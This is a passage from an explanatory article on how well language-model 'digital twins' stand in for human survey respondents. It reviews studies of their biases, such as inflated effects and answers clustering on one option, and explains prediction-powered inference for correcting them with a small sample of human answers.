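The next three rows of the table cover how opinions correlate. People who want stricter gun laws are somewhat more likely than others to support legal abortion, but many people hold only one of these views. It is much rarer for demographic twins to hold only one.

If two attitudes are related only through ideology, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with ideology. For demographic twins, whose attitudes have an average correlation of 0.57 with ideology, that product is about 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.32, which is most of the average correlation of 0.36 between their attitudes. For people, it is about 0.26 × 0.26 = 0.07, a little over half of 0.12. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages, but it fits the earlier finding that ideology and party account for most of a demographic profile's effect.

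Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found the same pattern across 28 language models. They gave the models demographic profiles, asked 52 attitude questions, and compared the answers with the 2024 GSS. They measured constraint, political scientists' term for how far a person's opinion on one issue limits their likely opinions on others. Constraint was substantially higher among the simulated respondents than among real ones. When they accounted for the traits in the profiles, constraint fell far more for the models than for people, so much of the excess came from those traits.

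The simulated answers also put too much weight on the main dimension of opinion and lacked the weaker patterns beneath it, which are often what researchers are looking for. Such a sample could badly mislead a political party about how many religious voters favor higher taxes, even if the totals for religion and taxes were both right.

Models can exaggerate the differences between groups of customers for the same reason. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tested how well models could choose which group to target. It found that they made the gaps between groups two to four times too large and would have led a team to target the wrong group in half of the American cases.

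### Effects that are too large

Researchers often report the result of an experiment as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Twins can inflate d if their average shifts too much or their answers vary too little. Suppose a message moves people's average rating by 0.5 points and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, so d is 0.33. If the twins' average moves by 1 point and their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.75, their d is 1.33. This is four times as large because the larger shift and the smaller standard deviation each double d.

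Park and colleagues ran five experiments on topics such as whether people see a harm as worse when someone intended it. The effects in people ranged from 0.04 to 0.90. The stronger reaction contributed more to the inflation than the low spread, which accounted for about 37% of it in twins with both sources.

The twins got the order of the effects nearly right. The correlation between their effect sizes and people's was 0.92, though with only five experiments, one more could change it a lot. That may be good enough for choosing which of several messages to test, but not for deciding how many people to recruit. The required sample is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the effect size, so overstating an effect 4.9 times makes the planned sample about 24 times too small.

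Small effects are harder to reproduce. One experiment tested whether people are more willing to harm someone they see as less than human, and the effect among participants was close to zero. Demographic twins and survey twins showed significant effects in opposite directions (0.23 and −0.16). Twins with an interview, with or without survey answers, correctly showed no significant effect. False positives may be common in other studies too. Özkan cites one in which 68% to 83% of effects absent in people were significant in synthetic data.

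### Combinations of answers that no twin gives

A sample of twins can match the real distribution of answers to every question even when no twin gives the same full set of answers as any real person. Here, four residents and four simulated residents vote on four town projects.

| | Library | Bus line | Pool | Park | Differences from the nearest other real person | Differences from the nearest simulated person |
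|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Carol | No | No | No | No | 1 | 2 |
| Dan | No | No | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Simulated 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | | |
| Simulated 2 | No | No | Yes | Yes | | |
| Simulated 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes | | |
| Simulated 4 | No | Yes | Yes | No | | |

Each project gets two Yes votes from the real residents and two from the simulated ones. But two of the real residents like nearly everything and two like nearly nothing, while every simulated resident likes exactly half.

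Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, turn this comparison into a score, the respondent coverage gap. They treat each person's full set of answers as a point and measure the distance to the nearest simulated person:

coverage gap = distance within which 95% of real people have a simulated neighbor / distance within which 95% of real people have another real neighbor

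With four residents, the largest distance can serve as the 95% mark, so the gap is 2 / 1 = 2. A fresh sample of real people would have a gap of about 1. Twins can match that without copying the original respondents if they are about as similar to them as other real people are.

The test used 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the ANES. Six language models simulated respondents. Each prompt included up to eight attributes, such as sex, age and party, and up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers. The test compared the models with three simple statistical generators. The first draws each answer separately, using only the share of people who chose each option. The second, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions. The third sorts people into two types and gives each type its own share for each option.

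| Source of the sample | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Other real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Two types of people | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Six language models, after correcting the totals for every question | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Separate draws for each question | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

Every language model did worse than a generator that draws each answer separately, ignoring all connections between a person's answers. This comparison favors the statistical generators, because the researchers fitted them to the same people they were trying to cover. Anyone with those data has less need for a simulation. Comparing the generators with the corrected language models is fairer, because those models also used the real totals. The corrected models did better than separate draws, so the way they combine answers has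 some value, but they still did worse than the copula.

The models missed real people in two ways. Kumagae and Kaneko distinguished these by measuring in the other direction, from each simulated person to the nearest real one. The people Llama 3.3 70B simulated were close to real people, but only to typical ones. On the ANES, Qwen3.5-9B instead produced respondents unlike anyone in the survey.

Simulating more people improved the scores slowly. Even with 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, three open models scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while separate draws reached 1.00. Putting all the simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt improved every model on both surveys, but no model matched the copula under any setting. None of these simulated respondents was based on an interview or a real person's survey answers, so twins given richer information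 might well cover people better.

### Pew's three polls

Pew Research Center tested twins as a replacement for a poll and gave them far more than demographics to work from.

#### What the twins knew

Pew Research Center built a twin for each of 6,700 panel members who had taken its January 2026 survey, 3,398 who had taken the March survey and 4,981 who had taken the April survey. The main model was Claude Opus 4.6. Each profile included the usual demographics and much else:

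- household income, county, marital status and children
- religious attendance, military service, disability and union membership
- how often the person uses the internet
- ideology, and turnout and vote choice in 2022 and 2024

The 71 additional items from a 2025 survey ranged from broad questions, such as whether morality requires belief in God, to specific issues, such as transgender athletes and cuts to future Social Security benefits.

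The surveys covered politics, immigration enforcement, foreign affairs, factual knowledge and sleep. For the March and April surveys, the twins began answering the day after each real survey closed, so opinion had little time to change.

#### How large the errors were

The twins' results differed from the human results by 12.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 to 15 points depending on the survey. Pew Research Center also broke the error down by group.

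| Group | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 12.4 |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 16.1 |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 13.6 |
| Black adults | 15.1 |
| Hispanic adults | 13.9 |
| Asian adults | 13.5 |
| White adults | 12.5 |
| High school or less | 13.6 |
| College graduates | 11.9 |

Results for small groups are noisier in any human poll, which could explain part of the differences by race. Republicans are far too numerous for this noise to explain their figure.

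The GSS questions have about three options on average. On a three-option question, the 11% mismatch that Park and colleagues found would be an average error of about 7 points per option, and their demographic twins would be off by about 16 points. The error for Pew's twins falls in between, despite their detailed profiles. Pew used an older model and often asked about recent events, so we can't tell from this rough comparison which difference matters most.

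#### A public that agrees too much

The 98% of twins who thought China gains more from trade with the United States were an extreme case of a common error, in which twins cluster on one answer much more than people do. Pew Research Center found that all of the twins thought China's influence was growing (62% of people did), 88% thought India's was (30% of people), and 92% thought Iran's had stayed the same (33% of people). On 47% of the questions, there was at least one answer option that no twin chose, which never happened with people.

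Even questions about daily life showed the pattern. When asked how often they have trouble falling asleep, 77% of twins chose "some days", compared with 36% of people. No twin reported sleeping four hours or less, or ten hours or more. It is hard to infer how someone sleeps from a profile with their politics and religion, so the model seems to have given nearly everyone a plausible middle value.

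Twins overstated how much people within a group agree. Pew Research Center reports that 86% of Democratic twins said it was bad for the country that some people have fortunes of over a billion dollars, compared with 45% of Democrats. Among Republicans, 95% of twins and 58% of people viewed Israel favorably. Among Hispanic adults, 97% of twins and 42% of people said they were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup. For everyone else, the World Cup figures were close, at 22% of twins and 25% of people, so reporting only the total would have hidden most of the error.

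The twins were also too sure and too well informed. According to Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), they chose "not sure" on 4% of the opinion questions that offered it, compared with 16% for people. They answered about 80% of 13 factual questions correctly, while people answered about half correctly. Although the model had been instructed that not knowing or being wrong was realistic, it sometimes answered "not sure" but almost never picked a wrong answer.

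#### Events the model had missed

Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) shows that twins can misjudge opinions that change over time. Approval of President Trump among real adults fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, but among the twins it was 46% both times. Nearly all of the error was among Republicans. In both surveys, 88% of their twins approved, while real Republicans' approval fell from 72% to 69%. The twins' answers may have stayed the same because their profiles recorded each person's 2024 vote, which doesn't change when a voter becomes disappointed.

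The twins also overstated support for the military strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, with 48% of twins in favor compared with 36% of people. But the errors didn't all favor the administration. Only 17% of twins accepted immigration officers covering their faces on duty, compared with 38% of people. Acceptance was too low even among Republican twins, at 35% compared with 67% of actual Republicans.

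More than 120 of the questions had appeared in earlier Pew surveys, and the average error on those was also 12 points.

#### Two models, two publics

For the January survey, Pew Research Center ran the same 6,700 twins on a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Its average error was 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Opus. Despite these similar averages, the two models were accurate on almost entirely different questions.

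| Opinion | People | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with how things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| Most big issues have clear solutions | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Trump voters who approve of Trump very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |

GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of a scale, while Opus tended to choose the middle. A newspaper would have described Trump's voters as fervent if it had used GPT-5.1 and as lukewarm if it had used Opus. Neither model stood out as strong on any topic, so a pollster could not have known in advance which model's answers to trust.

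### Remedies that researchers have tried

Adding more twins doesn't help much when the errors all lean the same way. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns increased the number of twins from 500 to 5,000, but the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Newer models, combinations of models and live news didn't help either, and some made the answers worse. Their twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval, where Pew's twins had failed, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The test was published by Verasight, a survey firm with a commercial interest in the answer.

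Raising the temperature barely increases the variety of answers. Özkan varied it from 0.3 to 1.3 and found that the spread of answers stayed at about half that of real people. A higher temperature makes each simulated person's answers more variable, but the missing variation is between people. In Kumagae and Kaneko's test, changing the temperature moved each model's coverage gap by at most 0.033.

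Asking a model what share of the population would choose each option works better than collecting one answer from each simulated person, at least for totals. Özkan compared the two methods using three models and Turkish data from the World Values Survey. With the first method, the share of answers that matched the real distribution rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. But the spread went from too small (0.40 to 0.56 times that of people's answers) to too large (1.26 to 1.37 times). A further adjustment that didn't change the average reduced it to 1.11 times.

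The same study shows why an accurate total needs further checking. Asked for the distribution of votes in a past Turkish election, the model came within about 5% of the official result, which was probably in its training data. When it simulated voters one by one, the largest party received 88.0% of the vote, compared with 42.6% in the real election. Since a distribution contains no individual answers, Özkan proposes assigning its answers to simulated people according to their profiles. This restores subgroups in principle, but Özkan found that the model's apparent knowledge of subgroups could be mostly recall and sensitivity to the prompt.

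*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporean respondents answering 27 questions about immigration and ethics. Putting the whole questionnaire in one prompt halved the cost and matched the human answers at least as well as asking a few questions at a time. Both methods produced moderately accurate averages, but the simulated answers varied too little, and the correlations between opinions were not much like those in the human data.

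## Combining twins with human answers

Peng and colleagues estimate that the average answer of a sample of twins is about as accurate as the average answer of ten people. In their 19 new studies, the twins' averages differed from the people's by 0.352 standard deviations on average. The square of that difference is about 0.12 times the variance of people's answers, close to the expected squared error of 0.1 times the variance for the average of ten randomly chosen people. Ten may be too high, because squaring an average error understates the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. If we compare the average sizes of the errors instead, the twins' average is about as accurate as the average of five people.

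Asking ten people gives an imprecise estimate, but their error is random, so asking 1,000 makes it ten times smaller. The twins' error is mostly a shared bias, which adding more twins doesn't reduce. To measure and remove that bias, researchers need some real people's answers to the same question.

### Correcting an average

Suppose a town has background information on 10,000 residents and wants to know their average support for a new library, from 0 to 10.

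1. Pick 1,000 residents at random and ask them. Their average answer is 5.9.
2. Build twins of all 10,000 residents in the same way, without giving any twin its person's answer.
3. Compare the 1,000 residents with their own twins. Those twins average 7.1, so they are 1.2 points too high.
4. Average the answers of the other 9,000 twins, which gives 7.0, and subtract the 1.2 points. The estimate for the town is 5.8.

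corrected average = average of the other twins − (average of the asked people's twins − average of the asked people)

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named the method and extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. For a simple average, the method is the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have long used, with a new source of predictions.

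Reordering the sum as 5.9 + (7.0 − 7.1) = 5.8 makes the twins' contribution clearer. The estimate starts from the human average, and the twins only adjust it for which residents happened to be sampled. The twins of the 1,000 residents rate the library slightly higher than the other twins do, so the 1,000 residents probably like it slightly more than the rest of the town. Any error that all twins share cancels out, because it is in both the 7.0 and the 7.1. If every twin gives the same answer, the adjustment is zero and the twins do not improve the estimate.

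The margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is

1.96 × √(variance of the twins' errors / n + variance of the twins' answers / N)

where n is the number of people asked and N the number of other twins. Suppose the residents' answers have a standard deviation of 3 and the twins' answers a standard deviation of 2. Without twins, 1,000 answers give a margin of 0.19 points. With twins whose across-person correlation with the residents is 0.56, the margin falls to 0.16. With a correlation of only 0.2 it rises to 0.21, so the town would have done better to ignore the twins.

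Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the adjustment a weight, w:

corrected average = average of the asked people + w × (average of the other twins − average of the asked people's twins)

Setting the weight to 0 leaves out the twins, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The researcher estimates the best weight from data on the people who answered.

### How many human answers the twins save

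With a very large number of other twins, their average is practically exact. The remaining uncertainty comes from the people who answered:

variance of the corrected average = variance of (person's answer − w × twin's answer) / n

If people's answers have standard deviation s, the twins' answers have standard deviation t, and the two have correlation r across people, the variance in the numerator is s² − 2wrst + w²t². It is smallest when w = rs/t, where it equals s²(1 − r²). The average of the human answers alone would have variance s²/n, so the corrected average is as precise as the average of n / (1 − r²) people's answers.

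The number of twins also matters. With N other twins and the best weight, the variance is

s² × [(1 − r²) / n + r² / (n + N)]

The twins can predict a share r² of the variation in people's answers. The random error from this share averages out over everyone, including people who didn't answer, while the error from the remaining variation averages out only over those who did. The table shows how many human answers would be needed without the twins to match the precision of 1,000 human answers combined with them.

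| Across-person correlation | 1,000 other twins | 10,000 other twins | Unlimited twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,005 | 1,009 | 1,010 |
| 0.2 | 1,020 | 1,038 | 1,042 |
| 0.4 | 1,087 | 1,170 | 1,190 |
| 0.64 | 1,258 | 1,593 | 1,694 |
| 0.9 | 1,681 | 3,793 | 5,263 |

The twins in the 19 new studies achieved a correlation of 0.2, and at that level an unlimited supply of them is equivalent to 42 extra people. The twins given interviews and survey answers reached 0.64 on the ordered GSS questions, which would be equivalent to almost 700 extra people. The estimate of almost 700 is somewhat too high, because 0.64 is a latent correlation and the ordinary one is probably lower.

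These are best cases because they assume that the researcher already knows the right weight. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the intervals from *PPI++* are guaranteed to improve on those from human answers alone only when samples are large. When human answers are scarce, which is when the method is most attractive, the estimated weight is noisy and can make the result less precise than human answers alone would. For normally distributed answers, the twins help only if the correlation exceeds 1 / √(n − 2), where n is the number of human answers. A correlation of 0.2 therefore needs more than 27 human answers, and one of 0.03 needs more than 1,100.

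### What has to be true

The people who answer must represent the others. A random draw from the same list guarantees this on average. If only the library's regular visitors reply, researchers learn how wrong the twins are about regular visitors, and the correction may be wrong for everyone else. (Weighting can repair this if the researchers know how the two groups differ.)

Correcting an estimate for the whole population can also make it worse for a subgroup. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, checked seven subgroups in an American diet survey after correcting the overall average. The error shrank for six but grew from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

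Researchers need separate human answers for building the twins and for correcting them. A model fine-tuned on people's answers will look more accurate for those people than it is for others, so a correction based on the same answers comes out too small. Choosing the best-fitting of ten prompts causes a milder version of the same problem.

Every extra twin also needs its own personal data, from a real member of the same population. Anyone who answers all the Twin-2K-500 questions could answer one more in ten seconds, leaving nothing to predict. Twins built from such detailed profiles can therefore save money only if the profiles existed before the question came up. Demographic profiles are available for whole populations, but the answers of twins built from them usually correlate too weakly with people's real answers to save much.

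### Right on average, wrong about who

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, by Wang and colleagues, defines statistical substitutability as the extent to which twins can reduce the number of human answers needed for a valid estimate. Twins meet the standard if an estimate from twins and fewer people is at least as precise as the one from the full human sample. The result applies to one quantity in one study, so twins that meet the standard for one question may not meet it for another.

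Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, each with two versions of a question, using the predictions that came with the dataset. Before calculating the correlation, they subtracted each version's average so that differences between the versions couldn't inflate it. The table shows five of the experiments, with effects in standard deviations.

| Difference between the versions | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation within versions | 1,000 human answers are worth at most |
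|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome framed as a loss or a gain | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 1,000 |
| Price to sell or price to buy | 1.68 | 1.35 | 0.072 | 1,005 |
| High or low number mentioned before an estimate | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 1,000 |
| Money already spent or not | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 | 1,000 |
| Lives saved as a percentage or a number | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 1,072 |

In the framing experiment, the twins' effect was close to the human effect, but their answers did not help predict which people would react more strongly than others. The last experiment had the highest correlation of the 12, but the twins' effect was in the wrong direction. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028.

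Wang and colleagues then imagined researchers who had recruited only 90% of their planned participants and wanted twins to make up the rest. Twins can replace a given share of participants only if r² is larger than that share, so replacing 10% requires a correlation of at least 0.32. None of the 12 experiments had a correlation that high, and all 500 simulated attempts at each failed. When the planned study was much smaller, with 128 people, the experiment on saving lives succeeded in 18% of attempts. Its real correlation was still too low, so these attempts probably succeeded because the correlation happened to look stronger in their samples.

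Personality tests and demographics may have little to do with framing effects, so Wang and colleagues added a study in which the profile should help because a respondent's party bears directly on the questions. In that study, published in 2020, Moore-Berg and colleagues asked 1,056 Democrats and Republicans how warmly they felt toward each party, how civilized they considered its members, and how they thought the other side would answer. Each side believed the other was about twice as hostile as it really was.

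Six language models simulated the respondents. Their average correlations ranged from 0.02 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.22 for GPT-5.4. A correlation of 0.22 improves an estimate about as much as surveying 5% more people, so relevant information helps only a little. GPT-5.4 had the highest correlation but not the most accurate averages. It misjudged the gaps between perceived and real hostility by 23 points on average, compared with 16 for Qwen3.8-27B. The real gaps were 24 to 38 points.

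In the same study, Wang and colleagues estimated the correction from Moore-Berg's respondents and applied it to twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants, who came from a different population and had not answered these questions. With 115 human answers, estimating the weight made the result noisier than human answers alone for all six models. For Llama 4 Scout, the variance was four times as large. The difference between the two groups of twins multiplies any error in the weight. This difference is close to zero when both groups come from the same population, so a properly drawn sample should avoid the worst of the added noise.

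### Spending a fixed budget

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, use the method to plan studies. They treat human answers as the gold standard and model predictions as observations that may or may not be informative. They then calculate how many of each to buy, given the price of each and the correlation between them.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. Under the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Whether the predictions are worth buying depends on whether they cost less than 1,275 more human decisions. At a few cents per prediction and several dollars per person, the two costs could be close.

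Krsteski and colleagues tested ways to use a small number of human answers to correct simulated ones. They used three survey questions, on diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, and four ways of simulating respondents with small language models. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. With 100 human answers and a tuned weight, the error fell to between 3% and 5%.

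The 100 randomly chosen people would have given an unbiased average even without the twins. The tuned weights on the twins' answers were only 0.05 to 0.3, so the estimates consisted mostly of the human average. The twins' contribution was a gain in precision of 1% to 7% on average and 14% at best. With the weight fixed at 1, every method was less precise than the 100 people alone.

Krsteski and colleagues also split 1,000 human answers from the diet survey between fine-tuning the model and correcting it. The error was smallest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Many researchers would use all 1,000 for fine-tuning, which leaves no way to measure the remaining error. Krsteski and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on all the answers only for people who need the simulated answers themselves, for example to ask follow-up questions.

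Hullman and colleagues ask of their own approach whether researchers still need the twins once they have enough human answers for a reliable correction. In most of the cases so far, researchers could have left the twins out and lost very little.

### Which method for which use

#### Drafting a questionnaire

Twins can help researchers draft a survey by finding ambiguous questions and instructions that respondents can't follow, or by narrowing twenty versions down to five. Uncorrected twins are good enough for this, and profiles containing only demographics often are too. The worst outcome is a poor draft, which a test with real people can still catch.

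Twins are less reliable for deciding whether an effect exists. Hullman and colleagues describe four simulated experiments in which a model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right. Both errors were among the smaller effects, and many effects in social science are small. It makes sense to also test one or two versions that the twins ranked low, to check how accurate the ranking is.

#### Filling in missing answers

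If a few hundred people have answered the question, a predictor trained on their answers is usually a better tool than the twins, as it was on the GSS. The correction also works with the predictor's output, as long as the researcher keeps some human answers out of the training.

It is risky to analyze the filled-in answers as if they were real data. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but when a regression used them without correction, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the errors are related to something else in the analysis. If twins overstate Democrats' donations by $10 and understate Republicans' by $10, the overall average can be right while the gap between the parties is off by $20. The regression version of prediction-powered inference corrects for this. For experiments,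 *mixedsubjects* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides free software that calculates corrected effects and divides a budget between people and predictions.

#### Estimating a population figure

1. Check whether a good survey has already asked the question. A recent human result is usually better than any twin.
2. If not, work out how many people a normal survey would need.
3. Find out whether suitable profiles already exist for many more people from the same population. If they don't, run the normal survey.
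4. Fix the model and the prompt, then ask a random sample of 100 or 200 people and calculate the correlation with their twins.
5. Compare it with what the twins would have to replace. Even with unlimited twins, saving a tenth of the human answers takes a correlation of 0.32, saving a quarter takes 0.5, and saving half takes 0.71.
6. If the correlation is too low, spend the rest of the money on people. If it is high enough, use the corrected average and publish the human average next to it.

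Given the correlations reported for twins so far, most new questions will fail at step 5. If nobody can be asked, the twins' average is a guess about as accurate as a poll of ten people, and a newspaper that prints it should say so. An error of 0.352 standard deviations is about 18 percentage points on a yes/no question that splits people evenly.

#### Deciding on behalf of one person

Correcting the average barely helps predict individual answers, because it shifts every twin's answer by the same amount and doesn't show which twins were wrong about their person. Krsteski and colleagues list this among the limits of their method.

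A precise estimate for a population is also much easier to get than an accurate prediction for one person. If twins' answers correlate at 0.64 with those of the people they represent, the typical error in predicting one person's answer is √(1 − 0.64²) = 0.77 times the error from guessing the average for everyone. These twins could add as much precision to a poll as almost 700 extra respondents, but they reduce the error for an individual by only 23%. At a correlation of 0.2, the reduction is 2%.

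So it is sensible to ask the person. A twin can draft a reply or sort a list of options for the person to approve, since a mistake there takes only a few seconds to fix. Before a twin does anything hard to undo, someone should test it on decisions of the same kind that this person has already made, and compare it with a simple program fitted to those decisions. This test is needed even if twins have a good average score across a thousand other people.
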